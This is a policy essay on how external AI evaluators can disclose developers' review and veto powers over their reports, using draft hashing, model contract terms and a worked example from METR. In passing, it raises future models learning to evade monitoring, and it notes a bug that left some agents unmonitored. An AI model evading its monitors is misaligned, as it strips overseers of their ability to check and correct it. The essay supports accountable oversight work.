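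The most useful figure on payment is the developer's share of the evaluator's income. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields have treated a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. They doubt that the same limits would suit frontier AI, which has very few potential clients. Evaluators could disclose the percentage even without an agreed limit. They should also give the dollar value of free credits and state whether the developer has already promised access to its next model.

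The answer about approval should come first when the evaluator prints the statement, because it tells readers how far to trust the rest.

### Separate sentences for the right and its use

An evaluator should use separate sentences to describe what the developer was legally able to do and what it did. "The developer did not block any of our findings" is true both when the developer had no veto and when it had one but was content with the report. The absence of a veto is reassuring about all of the evaluator's work with that developer, whereas an unused veto is reassuring about only one report, since the developer could still block the next.

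Accounts of a review often mention its purpose but not the reviewer's power over what gets published. In its post on external testing, OpenAI writes that it reviews *and approves* evaluators' publications. In the same paragraph, it lists three reports, including METR's on GPT-5, as published "after we reviewed it for confidentiality and accuracy". Someone who read only that phrase might think the review was a fact-check that the evaluator was free to ignore.

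The exact wording in this table is invented, but an evaluator could write sentences like these without revealing anything confidential about the model.

| Weak wording | Exact wording |
|---|---|
| "The developer reviewed this report for accuracy." | "The developer could forbid publication of this report. It read the full draft between 3 and 7 June and asked for four corrections. We made three." |
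| "We retained editorial control." | "The developer could remove confidential information but could not otherwise change or stop this report. It removed two test scores." |
| "We omitted some details for security reasons." | "The developer required us to remove one passage that could help attackers get past a filter. Without it, readers can't check our estimate of how well the filter works." |
| "The developer gave us extensive access." | "We asked for a version of the model without safeguards. The developer refused, so we don't know what the model can do without them." |
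| "We accepted no payment." | "We accepted no payment. The developer gave us credits worth about $400,000, and we used a quarter of them to test its model." |

The weak sentences could all be honest, which is why evaluators use them. The exact versions are longer, but they state dates, numbers and specific powers that someone could later show to be false. That gives the evaluator a reason to check them before signing.

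### The form applied to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol has one of the fullest disclosures any evaluator has attached to a report on a single model. This table fills in the form using what METR has published.

| Item | What METR published | What a reader still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's rights | METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR is free to publish whatever depended only on information that is now public. | Whether OpenAI had a deadline, when its right over the non-public parts ends, and what rights it had over any other account of METR's work |
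| Other people's influence | Nothing | Whether anyone outside METR and OpenAI saw or could change the draft |
| Changes | The review led to no changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone, or any others that METR considered problematic. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking for confidentiality and intellectual property. | Whether METR made minor changes, how many, and what they removed |
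| Refused requests | METR lists what it received, including a "railfree" version of the model, its raw chain of thought, a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. | What METR asked for and didn't get, and whether it refused any of OpenAI's requests |
| Withdrawal | Nothing | Whether OpenAI could have ended the evaluation without readers finding out |
| Payment, credits and access | Nothing in the post. Elsewhere METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies but uses free tokens from them. | What the tokens were worth, and whether OpenAI has promised access to its next model |
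| Approval of the statement | OpenAI had to approve the post, which includes the note on independence. | Whether OpenAI asked for changes to the note |

METR's disclosure is strongest where most evaluators publish nothing. It states OpenAI's legal right over the report separately from how OpenAI used that right, even though disclosing the right weakens readers' confidence in the report. The gaps in the disclosure don't suggest that METR was hiding anything, since nobody had asked it to cover the missing items.

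Two of the gaps affect how much a reader can rely on the conclusions. METR doesn't publish the benchmark scores from OpenAI that it relied on, and readers can't tell whether it removed them from its draft or never planned to publish them. METR also writes that only someone with deep access to OpenAI's internal systems could check whether future models had learned to evade monitoring. A reader would want to know whether METR asked for that access.

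METR could fill most of these gaps with a sentence each, if its contract allows it. OpenAI's published "Supplier" contract excerpts make the contract's own terms confidential, so an evaluator under similar terms might need permission to fill in almost every line of the form.

### Contract terms that make the form possible

An evaluator should settle its disclosure rights before the work starts, when neither side knows whether the findings will be embarrassing. Four terms would be enough for most of the form. This wording is a model that a lawyer would need to adapt.

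> The Evaluator may publish, without the Developer's approval, the terms on which the Developer reviews the Evaluator's text and an account of how the Developer used them. The Developer may require the Evaluator to remove a passage only if it contains (a) a trade secret, (b) information that would materially help someone cause serious harm or defeat a security measure, (c) legally privileged information, or (d) information that the Developer holds in confidence for someone else. The Developer must identify the passage and the ground in writing. If the Developer does not require a removal within five working days of receiving the text, it consents to publication. The Evaluator may announce the engagement, its purpose and its dates once the model is public or 90 days after the work ends, whichever comes first. If the engagement ends early, the Evaluator may say so.

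Permission to disclose the terms already has a precedent. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI could redact any non-public information in the Hugging Face investigation except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. The investigators therefore knew they could tell readers about OpenAI's redaction right, no matter how OpenAI later used it.

The grounds in the second term resemble a list from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that his list covers information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The model term replaces "commercially sensitive" with "a trade secret", because almost any bad result is commercially sensitive to the company selling the product. Developers would probably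 resist this change more than any other, because it would stop them removing a good deal of information that they now treat as confidential.

The evaluator and the developer will sometimes disagree about whether a passage contains a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for disputes over redactions and say it should not significantly delay the audit. The evaluator could publish on time with the disputed passage removed and marked as disputed, then restore it if the arbitrator decides it contains no trade secret. This would protect a real secret in the meantime, and the developer would gain little by starting a dispute just to delay the report.

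The right deadline depends on the work. METR had only five days between its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and publication, so even five working days might be too long for a test just before a launch. An assessment of a whole company could allow the developer a few weeks, as the US Government Accountability Office does for federal agencies. If the developer didn't respond by the deadline, the contract would no longer prevent publication, but the evaluator would still have to remove any dangerous detail it noticed, even one the developer had missed.

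The fourth term would still let a developer withdraw, but not silently. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a similar exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still tells the public the purpose and dates of the engagement. Such a clause may persuade reluctant developers to take part, but it also lets them suppress bad news. The 90-day delay protects the secrecy of a launch. It also covers a model the developer decides never to release, whose evaluation might otherwise stay secret for good.

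An evaluator can also commit itself without waiting for any developer to agree. It could announce that it will attach the form to everything it publishes and sign no contract that forbids this. If it then published a report without the form, readers would know something had gone wrong.

### Checking the answers with a deposited draft

Staufer and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify what evaluators disclose on their audit cards, and the same is true of this form. Medical researchers could compare authors' statements with the trial protocols because ethics committees had kept copies of the protocols. AI evaluators could create a similar record by depositing their drafts and publishing a cryptographic hash of each one.

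A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. SHA-256, a widely used method, gives 64 characters for a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing "3 of 10" to "2 of 10" gives a completely different one. The method is designed so that nobody can work back from the hash to the text or feasibly find a second text with the same hash. An evaluator that publishes the hash of its draft therefore commits itself to that draft without revealing it.

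Before hashing a short text, the evaluator needs to add a long random string to it so that others can't easily guess the text. Suppose an attestation reads "The model exceeded the threshold on 3 of 10 tasks", and a rival guesses everything except the score. Without the random string, the rival could hash the sentence with each of the 11 possible scores and see which hash matches. With a string of 32 random hexadecimal characters, the rival would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations for each score.

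The whole procedure would have five steps:

1. Before the developer sees any text, the evaluator finishes a draft, adds a random string and publishes the hash with the date.
2. The evaluator gives the draft and the string to a trusted third party, the *depositary*, who recalculates the hash and confirms that it matches.
3. The developer sends its requests in writing, and the depositary receives copies.
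4. The evaluator publishes the final text with the completed form.
5. The depositary compares the draft with the final text and the requests, then publishes a short finding, such as "We found 23 changes. The developer had requested four of them, and the evaluator's statement describes all four accurately."

The first step, hashing a draft, also has to come before any interim report, such as the one METR gave OpenAI on GPT-5. If the evaluator hashed only a later draft, the depositary would miss any changes prompted by the developer's reaction to the interim report.

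Without the depositary, readers would learn very little from the hash. Nearly every draft changes before publication, if only to fix a typo, so its hash will almost never match that of the final text. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what or why. The hash is useful mainly because it stops the evaluator from giving the depositary one draft and later claiming that the original was another.

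Evaluators could hash each paragraph of a draft separately to show which ones the review left unchanged. Suppose a draft has 40 paragraphs, and the evaluator publishes 40 hashes, each made with its own random string. After the review, it publishes the report and the strings for the 36 paragraphs that did not change. Anyone can then confirm that those 36 match the draft without trusting the evaluator or the depositary. The four unmatched hashes show that four paragraphs changed or disappeared, and the evaluator keeps their strings secret so that nobody can test guesses about the original wording.

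Published hashes would also make silent exits easier to notice. If an evaluator had published 12 draft hashes but only 10 reports, readers would know that two drafts had gone unpublished, though not which developers they concerned. This works only for evaluations that reached the draft stage, so a developer that expected bad news could leave before then.

The comparison can't show whether a change was improper. OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators make two extra visits to clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. A depositary comparing the first version with the last might have found hundreds of changes, many of them improvements. The written requests would help explain such changes, but a developer could make its most sensitive requests by phone.

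A deposited draft also can't reveal softening that happened before the draft existed. An evaluator that chose "limited" over "serious" because it expected trouble would deposit a draft containing the word "limited", and the depositary would find no change. The hash proves that the draft existed on a certain date, but not that the developer hadn't already seen or discussed it. If deposits became common, developers might start stating their preferences earlier, before there is a draft to compare with the published statement.

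The depositary would hold some very sensitive documents, so developers would have to agree to the choice of depositary, and the contract would have to permit the deposit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* already lists escrow as a way to handle evaluators' notes. Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body that would receive evaluators' full reports, including confidential material, but would conduct no evaluations itself. Such a body could also hold the drafts. Until one exists, a law firm or university could hold them, preferably one the developer neither chooses nor pays. For the most hazardous drafts, the depositary might have to make the comparison on the developer's premises and take no copy away.

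### Objections to the form

Developers may refuse access to evaluators who insist on the form, even though the form alone wouldn't take any power away from a developer. A developer could keep its veto as long as readers knew about it, and OpenAI has already accepted such disclosure in METR's reports. The four contract terms would require more of developers. An evaluator that couldn't get all four should prioritize permission to disclose the terms, because it could then report that the others were missing.

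A single evaluator that held out might lose the work to one that didn't, so the members of the AI Evaluator Forum would be in a stronger position if they all adopted the same form. Brundage and colleagues note that the Forum already recommends baseline standards for evaluators' agreements, and they list "publication constraints" among the things its AEF-1 standard covers. The form would therefore extend work the Forum has begun.

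Disclosures can also turn into boilerplate, and many readers had probably stopped reading METR's footnote by its third report on an OpenAI model. The form would reduce this problem by requiring facts that the evaluator has to look up for each report, such as the dates of the review and the number of changes the developer requested. The experiments on disclosure suggest that most readers would still skip the answers or fail to adjust for them, but journalists and other evaluators could notice if a developer's requests rose from two per report to 20.

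Reporting would burden small evaluators most. Staufer and colleagues raise this concern about their own audit cards, especially for evaluations with little time. Kalkar and colleagues suggest scaling requirements to the evaluator's size, so that a small one could rely on detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations where a large one might have a compliance team. If an evaluator logged requests as it worked, filling in the form would probably take an hour or two. Depositing drafts would take more work, so small evaluators could share a depositary or leave that part out and say so.

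Disclosure may also make small evaluators look worse. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report, states that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators. A newcomer that disclosed such a right would seem less independent than METR, whose October assessment Anthropic could not veto, even if the newcomer's work was just as good. Developers could make this fairer by publishing the terms they offer to each kind of evaluator, as OpenAI did in part with its excerpts. Readers would then see that the developer had set the terms, and the evaluator could cite them instead of explaining them.

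Some review prevents harm, and the model terms let developers remove hazardous details. But an overly detailed disclosure form could undo that protection. Attackers who read "We removed a description of how to get past the filter" would learn that a way exists. In such a case, the evaluator could write "one passage, removed for public safety" and give the depositary the full explanation.

A temporary redaction would often be enough for a weakness that the developer can fix. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that when METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. An evaluator could agree to leave such a bug out of the first version of its statement and restore it once the bug was fixed, with both dates on the form.
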